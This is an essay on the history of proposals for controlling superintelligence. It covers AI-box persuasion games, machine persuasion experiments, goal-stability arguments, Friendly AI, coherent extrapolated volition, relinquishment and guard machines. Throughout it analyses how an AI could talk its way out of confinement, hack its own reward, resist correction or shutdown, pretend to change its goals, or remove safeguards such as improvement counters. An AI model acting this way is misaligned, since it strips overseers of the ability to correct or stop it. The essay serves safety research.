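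Hal Finney (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, was impressed by the results but wondered how committed the gatekeepers had been. They had said they were firm, but he asked what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in at all. He suggested that other people question the gatekeeper in public before the game and offer reasons for holding out, so that everyone could see how strong the gatekeeper's resolve was. Yudkowsky liked the idea and promised to propose it next time. His three later games, which he played for the money and the gatekeepers played out of curiosity, were weaker on this point, since by his own account those gatekeepers did not seem sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them.

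A gatekeeper in a game also knows that releasing the AI will hurt nobody. Russell gave up $10, while a real gatekeeper might be risking everyone's life. The games played for larger stakes answer this objection slightly, because one gatekeeper let the AI out even though it cost him money. But the real job would be harder in other ways, because it would last for years and involve a far more capable opponent. If each conversation had an independent 1 per cent chance of persuading a real gatekeeper, the chance that he would give in at least once in 100 conversations would be about 63 per cent. Nobody knows whether the higher stakes of a real release would outweigh the longer exposure.

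Five games are too few to estimate the rate of release precisely. Even if Yudkowsky's five opponents had been a random sample, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 15 to 95 per cent. But they had sought out an argument about superintelligence, and one commenter on Tuxedage's report wondered whether such people take arguments more seriously than the general public does. Corwin avoided some of this self-selection by approaching his own subjects. Combining all the published results would not give a reliable rate either, because players choose whether to report their games.

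Colin Hales (2002), in *RE: AI-Box Experiments*, thought the scenario "nice as a game but flawed as a potential real situation". He had argued that an AI kept in a box would learn mostly about isolation and deprivation, and could not learn enough about its jailer to talk its way out. He preferred to bring an AI up in the open from the first day, though he admitted that this would either work or kill everyone. Yudkowsky mostly agreed about the limits of learning in isolation, but expected people to propose training an AI on the outside world and confining it afterwards. Hales's argument is much weaker now that language models learn a great deal about people from written text, since a developer can train one without connecting it to the outside.

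The most useful objection was that a real gatekeeper would not have to decide alone or on the spot. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Anders Sandberg (2002), who ran role-playing games, suggested giving the players a setting with a stronger reason to keep the AI in, and adding a public or a committee of gatekeepers. Yudkowsky was interested but wanted anyone who tried this to report it as role-playing, where both sides should have a fair chance of winning. In his own experiment, he said, finding that the AI's side had no chance would have been a fair result. Sandberg replied that good role-playing needs no winners, and proposed limits that would make the scenario useful for planning. The AI could only exchange information, and if it handed over computer code, people could examine it for years before deciding whether to run it. A commenter on the later lost game similarly said that he would respond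 to a real AI by thinking about its argument overnight and asking other intelligent people.

SoundLogic's experience suggests that such a delay could matter. When asked later, he said that after a fair bit of thought he no longer stood by his decision to release the AI, and he compared the experience to a phase. A rule delaying any release until the next day might have kept that AI in. Requiring several people to agree would also help, as long as the same argument did not persuade them all. But neither rule would stop Vinge's prisoner, who can escape without asking anyone to release him.

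The claim that Yudkowsky set out to test still fails despite these objections. Russell and McFadzean had resolved to keep the AI in, and each let it out after talking with another human. A superintelligence could plausibly do the same more easily, as people often conclude, but this assumes that the human playing the AI won through a skill that a machine could have more of, and the games contain no evidence about machines.

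### Measured persuasion by machines

There is now direct evidence of how persuasive machines are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with an AI or a human without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. The median conversation took 14 minutes. The results below are shifts in agreement beyond those in a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

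| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All of the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for another eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, but they still finished 4.1 points behind it.

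In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

Unlike a gatekeeper, these participants had not resolved to resist, and they lost nothing by changing an opinion about policy. The closest comparison to a gatekeeper is the people who opposed the proposal at the start. Of those who talked with an AI, 48 per cent ended up supporting the proposal, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders. About half of those who talked with an AI did not switch sides, even though opposing a policy is a much weaker commitment than resolving never to release a machine. The researchers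 had also told the AI systems to persuade, so the results don't show whether the systems would try it unprompted.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked the factual claims in the conversations and found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A gatekeeper who plans to question a confined AI until it has proved that it is safe would have to be much better than these participants at recognising falsehoods.

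Most of the persuasion wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This gives some support to making a gatekeeper wait before any release, but it does not show how much of the effect would wear off overnight, or what would happen if the AI kept talking to the gatekeeper during the wait.

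The AI's advantage also depended on how much it could write and how quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Gatekeepers could limit an AI's messages in the same way. That would have reduced these systems to the level of a skilled human persuader, but Yudkowsky got out of the box three times with that level of skill.

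## Giving the machine the right goals before it runs, 1997 to 2004

A gatekeeper who gives in does much less harm if the machine he releases has the right goals. Good had recommended giving such machines the aim of serving human beings but did not say how. Between 1997 and 2004, three people tried to work out how. Their proposals are all forms of motivation selection, so an escaped machine would keep the goals its designers gave it, whether or not they had chosen well.

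### A machine that can reward itself

In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, proposed a new discipline, the philosophy of superintelligence, and listed questions for it. He asked whether people could program such a machine beforehand to be good, or whether rules of that kind would clash with the flexibility of its thinking. He also asked whether it could outwit people into promoting its aims despite strict precautions against manipulation, and whether people could use one superintelligence to control another. He left these questions open and said they might not be the right ones. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build a superintelligence within 40 years.

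Bostrom worked through one example, which he called naive and very preliminary. It concerns a machine that understands its own workings and can change any part of them, for instance by rewriting its program. He called such a machine *autopotent* and thought that superintelligences would tend to become autopotent, with or without permission.

Suppose a superintelligence's makers want it to solve a hard physics problem and arrange for it to feel pleasure when it succeeds. If it ultimately wants pleasure, it can get that much more quickly by switching the pleasure on directly. It could even put itself into the exact state that solving the problem would have produced, or make the pleasure as intense as possible and let it last indefinitely. It would then have no interest in physics or anything else its makers cared about. Bostrom concluded that "no stable autopotent agent could be an egoistic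 hedonist".

His remedy was to make the solution itself the machine's goal. A machine with that goal would gain nothing by making itself feel pleased or believe that it had finished, because it could predict that the problem would still be unsolved. Similarly, a student who wants to understand medicine, rather than just hold a certificate, gains nothing by forging one.

The argument applies to a machine whose ultimate goal is the reward. But a machine trained with rewards may not end up with that goal, just as a child praised for reading may not end up reading for the praise.

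After an escape, a machine that wanted only its reward would have a reason to stop anyone who could cut its power, because they would threaten its endless supply of pleasure. Bostrom assumed that the machine was convinced its supervisors would not interfere, so it could switch on the pleasure and do nothing else. An external goal removes the problem of a machine guarding its reward, but Bostrom did not say how to state such a goal correctly, or how people could change it if they got it wrong.

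### Goals as estimates

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out a nearly book-length design for *Friendly AI*, an AI whose goals are beneficial to humans and stay that way as it improves itself. Yudkowsky planned for bad conditions, as an engineer designs a bridge for ten times the expected traffic. He assumed that the machine might go from modest ability to superintelligence in weeks or hours, that it could hide harmful thoughts if it had any, and that its programmers would make fundamental philosophical mistakes. He also assumed that nobody could constrain it by force. This ruled out any safeguard that depended on the machine being unintelligent or misinformed.

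In Yudkowsky's design, friendliness is the machine's only ultimate goal. It values everything else it does, including improving itself, only as far as it expects the result to be friendly. Asimov's laws overrule a robot's other aims, but Yudkowsky's machine would need no such override because it would see no value in a plan that does not lead to friendliness.

The central difficulty is that a machine that is certain of its goals has a reason to resist correction. Yudkowsky gave the example of a machine with three goals whose programmers want to delete the third. The machine judges the deletion by the goals it has now. Its future self will pursue all three goals if it stops the programmers but only two if it lets them proceed, so it stops them.

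Yudkowsky's solution was for the machine to treat its description of friendliness as a possibly mistaken estimate of what friendliness is. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the current description, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the plan has an 81 per cent chance of being friendly. The machine then has a reason to improve the description, and it can use its programmers as a source of information about friendliness. In another of his examples, the machine has a 90 per cent chance of choosing correctly if it asks them and a 50 per cent chance if it does not, so asking is worthwhile as long as it sacrifices less than 40 per cent of what is at stake. However, a machine that was already 90 per cent sure of choosing correctly would gain nothing by asking.

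Yudkowsky also calculated how much weight a machine should give a programmer's word. In his calculation, the machine first assigns a 90 per cent probability that an action is friendly. It then considers 100,000 possible worlds and estimates how many have the programmer approving, objecting or saying nothing.

| What the programmer says | Worlds where the action is friendly | Worlds where it is unfriendly | Resulting chance that it is friendly |
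|---|---|---|---|
| "Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| "Unfriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

A single objection from the programmer therefore reverses a fairly confident belief, and the machine defers to the programmer without a rule requiring obedience. If the programmer says nothing, the machine becomes slightly more confident, because the programmer is more likely to object to a bad action than a good one.

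The figures are invented, and the result depends on the machine believing that its programmers know what friendliness is and report it honestly. If it thought their statements had no connection with the truth, its confidence would stay at 90 per cent whatever they typed. The programmers are also the source of the machine's trust in them, at least at first, which Yudkowsky admitted is circular. If the machine later read about human nature and saw a 0.2 per cent chance that its programmers were badly deluded, nothing they said could raise its confidence above 99.8 per cent. A deliberate lie would do more damage than an honest mistake, because the machine would have to doubt everything they had told it, including that they could be trusted. Yudkowsky therefore insisted that programmers never overstate their confidence, even to make the machine safer.

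Bostrom's problem with reward can also recur if the machine's idea of friendliness changes whenever certain keystrokes arrive, because the machine may come to pursue the keystrokes. Yudkowsky distinguished three ways the machine could represent its goal. If it aims to satisfy the contents of a file labelled "friendliness", it can replace them with something easier to satisfy. If it aims at a fixed description, it has no reason to cheat, but it will defend the description against its programmers. If it aims at the real thing and treats the description as only an estimate, it should neither cheat nor resist correction. Editing the file would not change what is friendly, just as recording that the sky is green would not change the sky. Yudkowsky explained what this third kind of machine would have to do, but nobody had built one.

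### Repairing the design and slowing a sudden rise

A machine that can correct its estimate of friendliness may still have a flaw in the part that does the correcting. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a programmer who tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The AI takes this as an instruction to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. An AI with a fixed goal refuses to be corrected, because a correction would mean fewer copies. An AI that aims to make the programmer satisfied with its goals offers to rewire his brain. A better version accepts the correction, but it has already transformed the American Midwest while they were talking. The last version checks with him before acting, because it has been wrong before and a ten-second delay does far less harm than a mistake of that size.

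Yudkowsky proposed what he called *causal validity semantics* to deal with flaws in the design itself. The machine would see its own code as the result of a chain of causes that began with its makers' intentions, and would treat any interference along the way as an error to undo. If it set out to type "friendly" and a stray "q" appeared after the "r", it would delete the "q" because it had not intended to type it. It would treat a programmer's typing mistake, a hardware fault or a badly designed goal system the same way. If the programmers realized that the whole approach was mistaken, the machine should be able to agree and rewrite itself as they should have written it.

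This is more ambitious than letting people edit a list of goals, and harder to specify. The machine needs some correct understanding of its makers to tell an intention from an accident. Yudkowsky conceded that such a design would need some correct content at the start, and called his conclusions "very tentative". He wrote that building a Friendly AI is "an act of creation, not persuasion or control", and that the machine should help to build its own safeguards because it could see the need for them.

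Yudkowsky did propose one mechanical safeguard against a sudden rise in ability, which was to give every self-improving program a counter that recorded each improvement it made. His example was a program like Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat had written to discover and improve rules of thumb, including the rules it used to make discoveries. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had considered Eurisko dangerous, and the only protection against runaway improvement was that it turned out to be impossible.

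Yudkowsky proposed that a self-improving program count the improvements it made without a programmer's approval. If an ordinary day brought 1,000 improvements, the program would stop improving itself and call for help at 50,000 unapproved ones, then save its state and shut down at 51,000. For programs of intermediate intelligence, he added an automatic shutdown at 51,050 in case the program ignored the first two limits. Programmers who approved the changes at the end of each day would never trigger these limits by accident. If the pace rose to 10,000 improvements an hour while nobody was watching, the program would stop improving itself after five hours. Yudkowsky wanted the program to check the total after every improvement, since a fast machine could improve a great deal within an hour.

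Programmers could have installed the counter in 2001 with little effort. But Yudkowsky pointed out that it counts improvements without judging their importance, so it would miss a machine that became dangerous in fewer than 50,000 steps. A machine that understood its own code might also mistake the counter for a bug and remove it. He therefore wanted a more mature machine to have a goal of slowing down, based on the belief that too much improvement without outside guidance might make it unfriendly. An escaped machine would still hold that belief, but the programmers' approvals would probably not reach it, and it would keep the limit only as long as it thought it still needed their guidance.

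Yudkowsky expected the machine to eventually stop needing its programmers' input. He described a point at which it understands them so well that it can predict everything they would tell it, so their words give it no new information. If it is friendly, it does whatever they would have had good reason to ask. In this design, people influence the machine only by knowing something it does not, so after that point they could no longer stop it by objecting.

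In Yudkowsky's view, if the designers were wrong about what friendliness meant but the machinery for learning it worked, an escaped machine would keep correcting the mistake, and might come back to ask questions while it still had something to learn. He offered no remedy if the machinery itself was faulty, writing, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." He called an unfriendly superhuman AI loose on the internet "definitely a total loss", and thought that one locked in a basement with only a text terminal was probably a total loss too.

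### Rewarding the machine for human happiness

Also in 2001, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison made a simpler proposal. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build this learned ability into more intelligent machines as the basis of their values. Human happiness would reinforce the machines' behavior, and unhappiness would discourage it.

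Hibbard's plan gives an engineer a starting point, which much of *Creating Friendly AI* does not. Hibbard complained that the Singularity Institute's guidelines didn't tie their words about values to anything observable, so designers with bad motives could interpret them however they liked. He also had a different view of who should choose the goal. In *Comments 1 rebuttal* he called it an ethical imperative to design machines that value the happiness of all humans, and said that democracies settle high-stakes ethical issues politically. Yudkowsky replied in a May 2003 exchange that democracy "does not confer infallibility" and that Congress did not understand how little it knew.

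They mainly disagreed about what the machine would do once it was powerful. Yudkowsky argued that it could satisfy its values with a drug that made everyone look and sound happy, or by replacing people with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He added that the plan would appear to work as long as the machine lacked the power to do this, or expected to lose the resulting fight. If so, tests on a weak machine would not reveal the flaw, which could first appear after an escape, when the machine was free to pursue the signs of happiness instead of happiness itself.

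Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky had described a reflex, whereas an intelligent mind uses a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its actions. Such a model would connect human happiness with family life, food, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. Babies at first love their mothers for simple things like warmth, milk and smiles, and as they learn, those simple values grow into a rich concern for a person. Hibbard said he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but his model of the world had never led him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

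The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky asked in a draft book chapter whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Yudkowsky said that other researchers had made similar mistakes, and that he chose Hibbard because Hibbard had published his. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the example contradictory because it required a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later essay, suggests that most lay readers would agree with Hibbard.

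Hibbard was right that a superintelligence could tell pictures of faces from real people. Yudkowsky replied that this ability does not determine which one it wants. If pictures of faces trigger the built-in reinforcement, a machine that wants the reinforcement will make pictures, even though it knows they are not people. Similarly, diet cola still tastes sweet to someone who knows that the sweetener contains almost no energy. Adding a layer of learning, in which people tell the machine whether it has understood happiness correctly, moves the problem to their feedback. Yudkowsky suggested that the machine could then build tiny speakers that praised it.

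Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the machine's ultimate values would change as its understanding grew, and neither had an experiment that could settle the question. Hibbard's comparison with babies is evidence that this can happen in humans, but babies are born with brains that evolved to form such attachments, and a machine would have something similar only if its designers knew how to build it. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Hibbard later argued that people learn what others value by being close to them for a long time, and that much more intelligent machines should be able to do the same. That is a good reason to expect the machine to know what people value, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection.

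If Hibbard was right, people would keep some influence over an escaped machine, because their distress at the escape would count against whatever it was doing. But a machine that sought only the signs of happiness could improve its score by making people unable to show distress.

### Why a good goal lasts, and a bad one too

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) argued that the first superintelligence might have no rivals and be able to block any attempt to interfere with its top goal, for example by killing its opponents or persuading them to change their behaviour. He doubted that isolation would be enough, and cited Yudkowsky's AI-box games as preliminary evidence that a confined machine could talk its way out. He therefore thought the best approach was to give the machine a top goal of friendliness towards people.

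Bostrom expected the goal to last because a friend who tries to turn himself into someone who wants to hurt you is not really your friend. More generally, a machine that wants X would use that goal to judge whether to make itself want Y instead. It would refuse the change because it would probably do less to bring about X afterward. Bostrom claimed only that a friendly machine would not deliberately give up its friendliness. He limited the argument to machines with a clearly identified top goal, since humans have many competing drives and may have no top goal. For this reason, he recommended building the machine with such a goal.

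The argument holds whether or not X is good. Bostrom's example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist "with all its might" any attempt to change this goal. Suppose it expects to make a billion paperclips if it keeps its goal, and a thousand if it lets people change the goal to curing disease. Agreeing would mean 999,999,000 fewer paperclips, which is worse by the machine's own standard. It would give no weight to the cured patients, even if it understood exactly why people care about them. Bostrom wrote that if the programmers made a big mistake in designing its goals, the machine might turn first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

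He also worried about goals that sound better than making paperclips. The makers might build a machine that serves only them, or one that creates a "false utopia", a world that people today might think desirable but that has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. People might not notice such a mistake before the machine escaped, because it would be doing roughly what they had asked. Afterwards, it would defend the mistaken goal as firmly as it would defend making paperclips.

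The argument covers only deliberate changes, so a machine could still lose its goal through a faulty upgrade or a damaged copy. Such an accident might make a harmful machine harmless, but it could just as well do the reverse, so nobody could rely on it. Yudkowsky had noted another exception in 2001. If people threaten to destroy a machine unless it changes its goal, changing may be rational, although pretending to change would be more rational if the machine could get away with it. After an escape, the threat would have little effect because people could no longer reliably carry it out.

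Bostrom also suggested that people would not have to define the goal in every detail. They could ask the superintelligence to work out what they meant, or what they would have wanted after thinking for a very long time. This would help only if its goal were already to do what they meant, because a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips could answer the question correctly and still go on making paperclips.

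Bostrom's advice is in tension with Yudkowsky's design here. A fixed, explicit top goal is very stable and very hard to correct. A machine that treats its goal as an estimate has a less stable goal, but by Bostrom's reasoning it would still protect its method of estimating. If that method was to learn from people in general, people could keep correcting its mistakes until it had nothing more to learn. But if the designers had accidentally taught it to consult only a few people, or a signal it could produce itself, it would protect that method too.

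Omohundro (2008) argued that without special precautions, even a robot with no harmful purpose would resist being turned off, try to copy itself to other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things simply because it had a goal, since being switched off or short of resources makes almost any goal harder to reach. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, added the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, nobody can count on an escaped machine to become kinder as it becomes more intelligent. Researchers later looked for exceptions to Omohundro's conclusion through formal work on machines that accept being switched off.

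### What people would want if they knew more

By 2004 Yudkowsky had proposed a more definite goal, which he called *coherent extrapolated volition*. The machine would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. It would then act on the wishes that people turned out to share, rather than follow a list of values.

The word "extrapolated" refers to the gap between what people choose and what they want. Suppose someone wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, and wrongly guesses that it is in the first. He asks for the first box, but he would ask for the second if he knew what was inside, so a helpful machine would give him the second. This reasoning is much less certain when the missing knowledge is about ethics, because learning it might change what the person wants in ways that nobody can check.

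The proposal grew out of part of *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky wanted the result not to depend on which team built the machine, and suggested basing it on what nearly all humans have in common. He gave the example of two children arguing over a candy bar. One wants all of it and the other wants to split it evenly. Giving the first child three-quarters would be a compromise between their demands, but he thought most people would see half each as fair. Selfish wishes would tend to cancel out across humanity, since each favours a different person, while wishes for fairness would add up.

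The 2004 version included several safeguards against error. If the machine could not predict what people would want, or if their extrapolated wishes conflicted, it was to give those wishes less weight or leave the matter alone. It would need broader agreement to steer people towards a narrow range of futures than to keep them out of one, so that humanity could reject an outcome more easily than choose one. The programmers would supply only the starting procedure, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could then revise or replace. Giving the builders no special say in the outcome was also meant to give people less reason to fight over who built the machine.

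Yudkowsky also considered a final check by a human, whom he called the Last Judge. This person would look at the future the machine was about to bring about and could veto it once. The judge could not ask for changes, because someone who can keep adjusting the result until he likes it ends up imposing his own values on everyone else. The veto could catch an obvious disaster, but it would be much less useful against a false utopia, which the judge might like, or a future so unfamiliar that he could not tell whether it was a disaster or something wiser people would choose. He would also have to rely on the machine to show him that future accurately.

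Nobody knows whether humanity's wishes would converge in this way. People who disagree about religion or punishment might agree if they shared all the relevant facts, or might only find better arguments for their own side. If they still disagreed about nearly everything, the machine would do very little, which would be safe but would not protect anyone from the next machine. Yudkowsky did not think choosing the goal was the main problem. The machine also had to keep its goal while rewriting itself, and he warned that arguing about what that goal should be was a tempting distraction from the technical work.

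If the machine correctly extrapolated what people would want on reflection, it might hand control back to them after an escape, provided that they would want this. If it extrapolated wrongly, their protests might not help, because it is designed to follow what people would ask for if they understood more, rather than what they actually ask for. It could therefore treat a demand to shut down as a mistake. The Last Judge could have stopped the machine before it acted, but his veto would be useless if it escaped before he was asked.

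## Not building it, guarding it with other machines, or enhancing humans

Confinement, built-in rules and well-chosen goals all depend on the superintelligence itself staying confined or having the right goals. Some writers instead considered refusing to build it, using other machines to guard against it, or raising human intelligence until the machine no longer outclassed people.

### Joy's case for relinquishment

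Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, proposed "relinquishment", which meant no longer developing the most dangerous technologies and giving up the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He saw this as the only realistic course. Bill Joy was cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and his essay in *Wired* covered genetic engineering, nanotechnology and intelligent robots. All three could produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a robot that can build robots may soon become a great many. These technologies also don't require rare materials or large facilities, so a small group with the right knowledge could do enormous harm. Joy expected computers powerful enough for an intelligent robot by about 2030.

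Joy thought people had to do this early, because ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining or refining and anyone can copy them. The history of the atomic bomb worried him. Fear that Hitler might get the bomb had driven the American project, but the physicists carried on after Germany surrendered. Joy suspected they did so mainly out of momentum, since the first test was almost ready. A 1946 plan to put nuclear work under international control failed, and within ten years both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs.

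His hopeful example was biological weapons, which the United States gave up without waiting for anyone else. Such weapons are hard to invent but easy to copy, so a country that developed them would be helping its future enemies. This reasoning applies well to a superintelligence, whose program would be much easier to steal than to write. But the example is a poor model for enforcement, because the 1972 convention that bans biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years after signing it.

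Joy accepted that compliance would be difficult to check, and more so the more the forbidden work resembled legitimate work. In 1945 governments could separate military from commercial nuclear technology fairly well, and instruments could detect the radioactivity from a test. But a company training a dangerous AI might use the same computers and methods as one training a harmless AI. Joy wanted inspections in cyberspace as well as at physical sites, and new protection for trade secrets so that companies would tolerate the inspections. He also wanted scientists to report violations even if they suffered greatly for it.

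### Whether a ban can hold

*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply published in May 2000, called Joy's ideas about relinquishment unrealistic. The usual objection was that a ban would let someone else take the lead, as Vinge had already argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, added that banning whole fields would drive research underground and leave the expertise with the least responsible people. He favoured giving up only narrow, specific applications.

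Drexler had reached a similar conclusion about nanotechnology in 1986. He thought that only universal policing on a totalitarian scale could stop independent development indefinitely, and that such policing would be about as dangerous as the development it prevented. He preferred to hand out safe, limited versions of the technology so that fewer people would have a reason to develop their own.

Vinge's objection assumes that whoever builds the machine first will benefit. A government that expected its own machine to escape would have no reason to build it first. But governments and companies disagree about the danger, and without an enforceable ban, the least worried one decides for everybody whether to build it.

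How long a ban lasts depends heavily on how many organizations can break it. Suppose 20 could build a superintelligence, and each has a 1 per cent chance every year of doing so in secret. The first would succeed after about five and a half years on average. If only three could build one, the average wait would be about 34 years. Cheaper hardware would put it within reach of more organizations, so a ban is probably best seen as a delay, and its value depends on what people do with the time.

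In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organization, published a statement of this kind. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. This asks for much less than Joy did, because it leaves most AI research alone. By Joy's own test, the prohibition is still hard to verify, because developers themselves may not know that a system is superintelligent until it already is. The title of a July 2026 open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", refers to the speed of development. Controlling that is a more modest goal than controlling whether development happens at all.

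A ban on building superintelligence gives people no way to stop one that someone builds anyway and that then escapes. Those who obeyed the ban may also know less about such machines than whoever broke it. If a government had enforced the ban by registering every large computer, it would at least have a list of places to search.

### Agar's case against waiting

Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, argued that people did not need to delay human-level AI until they knew how to control its successors, as Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had urged. Nicholas Agar, a philosopher at Victoria University of Wellington, agreed that nobody had a solution, but he argued that people can reasonably expect to solve some unsolved problems. In 2015, for example, the best electric car could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. Engineers might not yet have been able to build a battery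 good for 600, but they knew roughly how to get there. Nobody has a comparable idea of how to fetch a live Tyrannosaurus from the past. Agar put the control of AI in the same class as the battery. He expected the solution to come from progress in AI itself, so delaying AI would delay the solution too.

He also noticed a weakness in the case for waiting. If a superintelligence could get round every measure people took, as Bostrom's examples seemed to suggest, waiting would achieve nothing and people would have to abandon AI altogether.

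Agar was optimistic because he expected machines to learn to act in the world gradually. IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city, but it could not plan a trip there. He expected the first machines with goals of their own to be similarly clumsy. A medical computer that acquired the goal of giving people cancer would have to work out how they would react when it started recommending tobacco and sunbeds. He thought people would notice its early attempts and correct its programming, and could keep correcting it as it became more capable, much as parents bring up a child.

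The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 fits part of this forecast, since systems well below superintelligence misbehaved and people found out. Correcting such systems is harder than Agar supposed. He imagined programmers rewriting the offending lines of code, but developers train today's agents, so there may be no such lines. Developers can retrain an agent and watch whether it behaves better, but, as Yudkowsky objected to Hibbard, a machine may behave well only while it is weak. Engineers can also build another battery after one fails a test, but they may not get a second attempt at a superintelligence.

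Agar was right that a delay can hold up work on control, because researchers cannot test their methods on machines that do not exist. But this is a reason to keep building machines, each slightly more capable than the last, and to check each one before going further. It does not support going as fast as possible, because that would give people fewer of the second chances he was counting on.

He compared the remaining risk with that of a morning jog, which slightly raises the chance of a heart attack that day but is worth it for the benefits. The benefits he had in mind for AI were large, including better cancer treatment. Unlike a jogger, though, the developers of a superintelligence would be risking everyone's life.

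### Active shields

Drexler's active shields would provide something to use against a machine that is already loose, which neither Joy's advice nor Agar's does. He pictured them as microscopic machines that work like white blood cells, patrolling the environment and destroying dangerous replicators. Ordinary engineering systems only have to cope with nature and clumsy users, but a shield also has to withstand anything an intelligent enemy might design.

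To develop defences, Drexler proposed running both sides of an arms race inside sealed laboratories. Engineers, hobbyists and automated design systems would compete to build threats and defences, and the winning defences would go on to larger trials in Earthlike environments in space. He argued that this could succeed because the defences of living things still work, even though bacteria and viruses have had a billion years to overcome them and often do. He also argued that a defender has supplies and allies nearby, while an attacker in guarded territory has only what it can gather in secret. Drexler thought such examples also suggested that AI systems could control other AI systems.

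Guarding a superintelligence with other machines is more promising after an escape than anything that depends on human reactions. The guards would run on separate computers, so they would still be in place after the escape, and they could respond as fast as the escaped machine acts. Current emergency plans include defensive AI for similar reasons.

Joy considered the shields themselves extremely dangerous. He wrote that nothing could prevent one from developing an autoimmune disorder and attacking the living world it was supposed to protect. "Nothing" is too strong, since most people's immune systems do not kill them, but false alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose that guards watch ten million computer systems, and that each harmless system has a one-in-a-million chance of setting them off on any day. The guards would shut down about ten harmless systems a day, or 3,650 a year, even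 if no machine ever escaped. If those systems included hospitals or power stations, people would soon demand guards that were slower to act, which would help a machine that really had escaped.

### Moravec's law-abiding companies

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a legal version of the same idea. He set it out in his 1993 essay *The Age of Robots*, before the 1999 book he is usually associated with, *Robot*. He expected fully automated companies to take over nearly all production by the middle of the 21st century, with humans living on the taxes those companies paid. Robots would not be allowed to vote, and he thought the vote would be one of the very few advantages humans kept.

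Each company would have powerful modules for reasoning and much simpler ones that scored possible outcomes as good or bad. Humans would write the law into the simple modules, perhaps including all of corporate law and protections for human rights. Such a company would have no desire to cheat and would shut itself down rather than break the law. Moravec admitted that companies might interpret the laws creatively, so the laws would need a period of tuning.

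He also planned for the possibility that an accident or a malicious person would produce a rogue company with superhuman intelligence. "Police" clauses in the laws of all the other companies would make them act against it together, by refusing to trade with it or, if necessary, by force. Antitrust clauses would limit collusion and make any company that grew too large divide into competitors.

In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted in a database of predictions at Elon University, the writer Charles Platt objected that Moravec was adding a second set of rules to deal with robots that had broken the first. Platt said the system still seemed fundamentally unstable. Moravec agreed and said everything would depend on how people created it.

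The police clauses still help. If only one company's laws failed, that rogue would face thousands of companies whose laws still worked. The clauses would help far less if the same flaw affected every company, for example because a clever interpretation discovered by one was available to all the others with the same laws.

### Whether the guards could do the job

Whoever builds the guards first controls them initially. Drexler expected this to be a "leading force", probably an organization under one government or an alliance of governments, and he asked readers to pretend that it consisted of well-meaning people. He expected it to use its temporary military superiority to keep any rival from catching up, so the shield would never have to face an enemy with the resources of half a continent. Everyone else would have to trust the leading force permanently.

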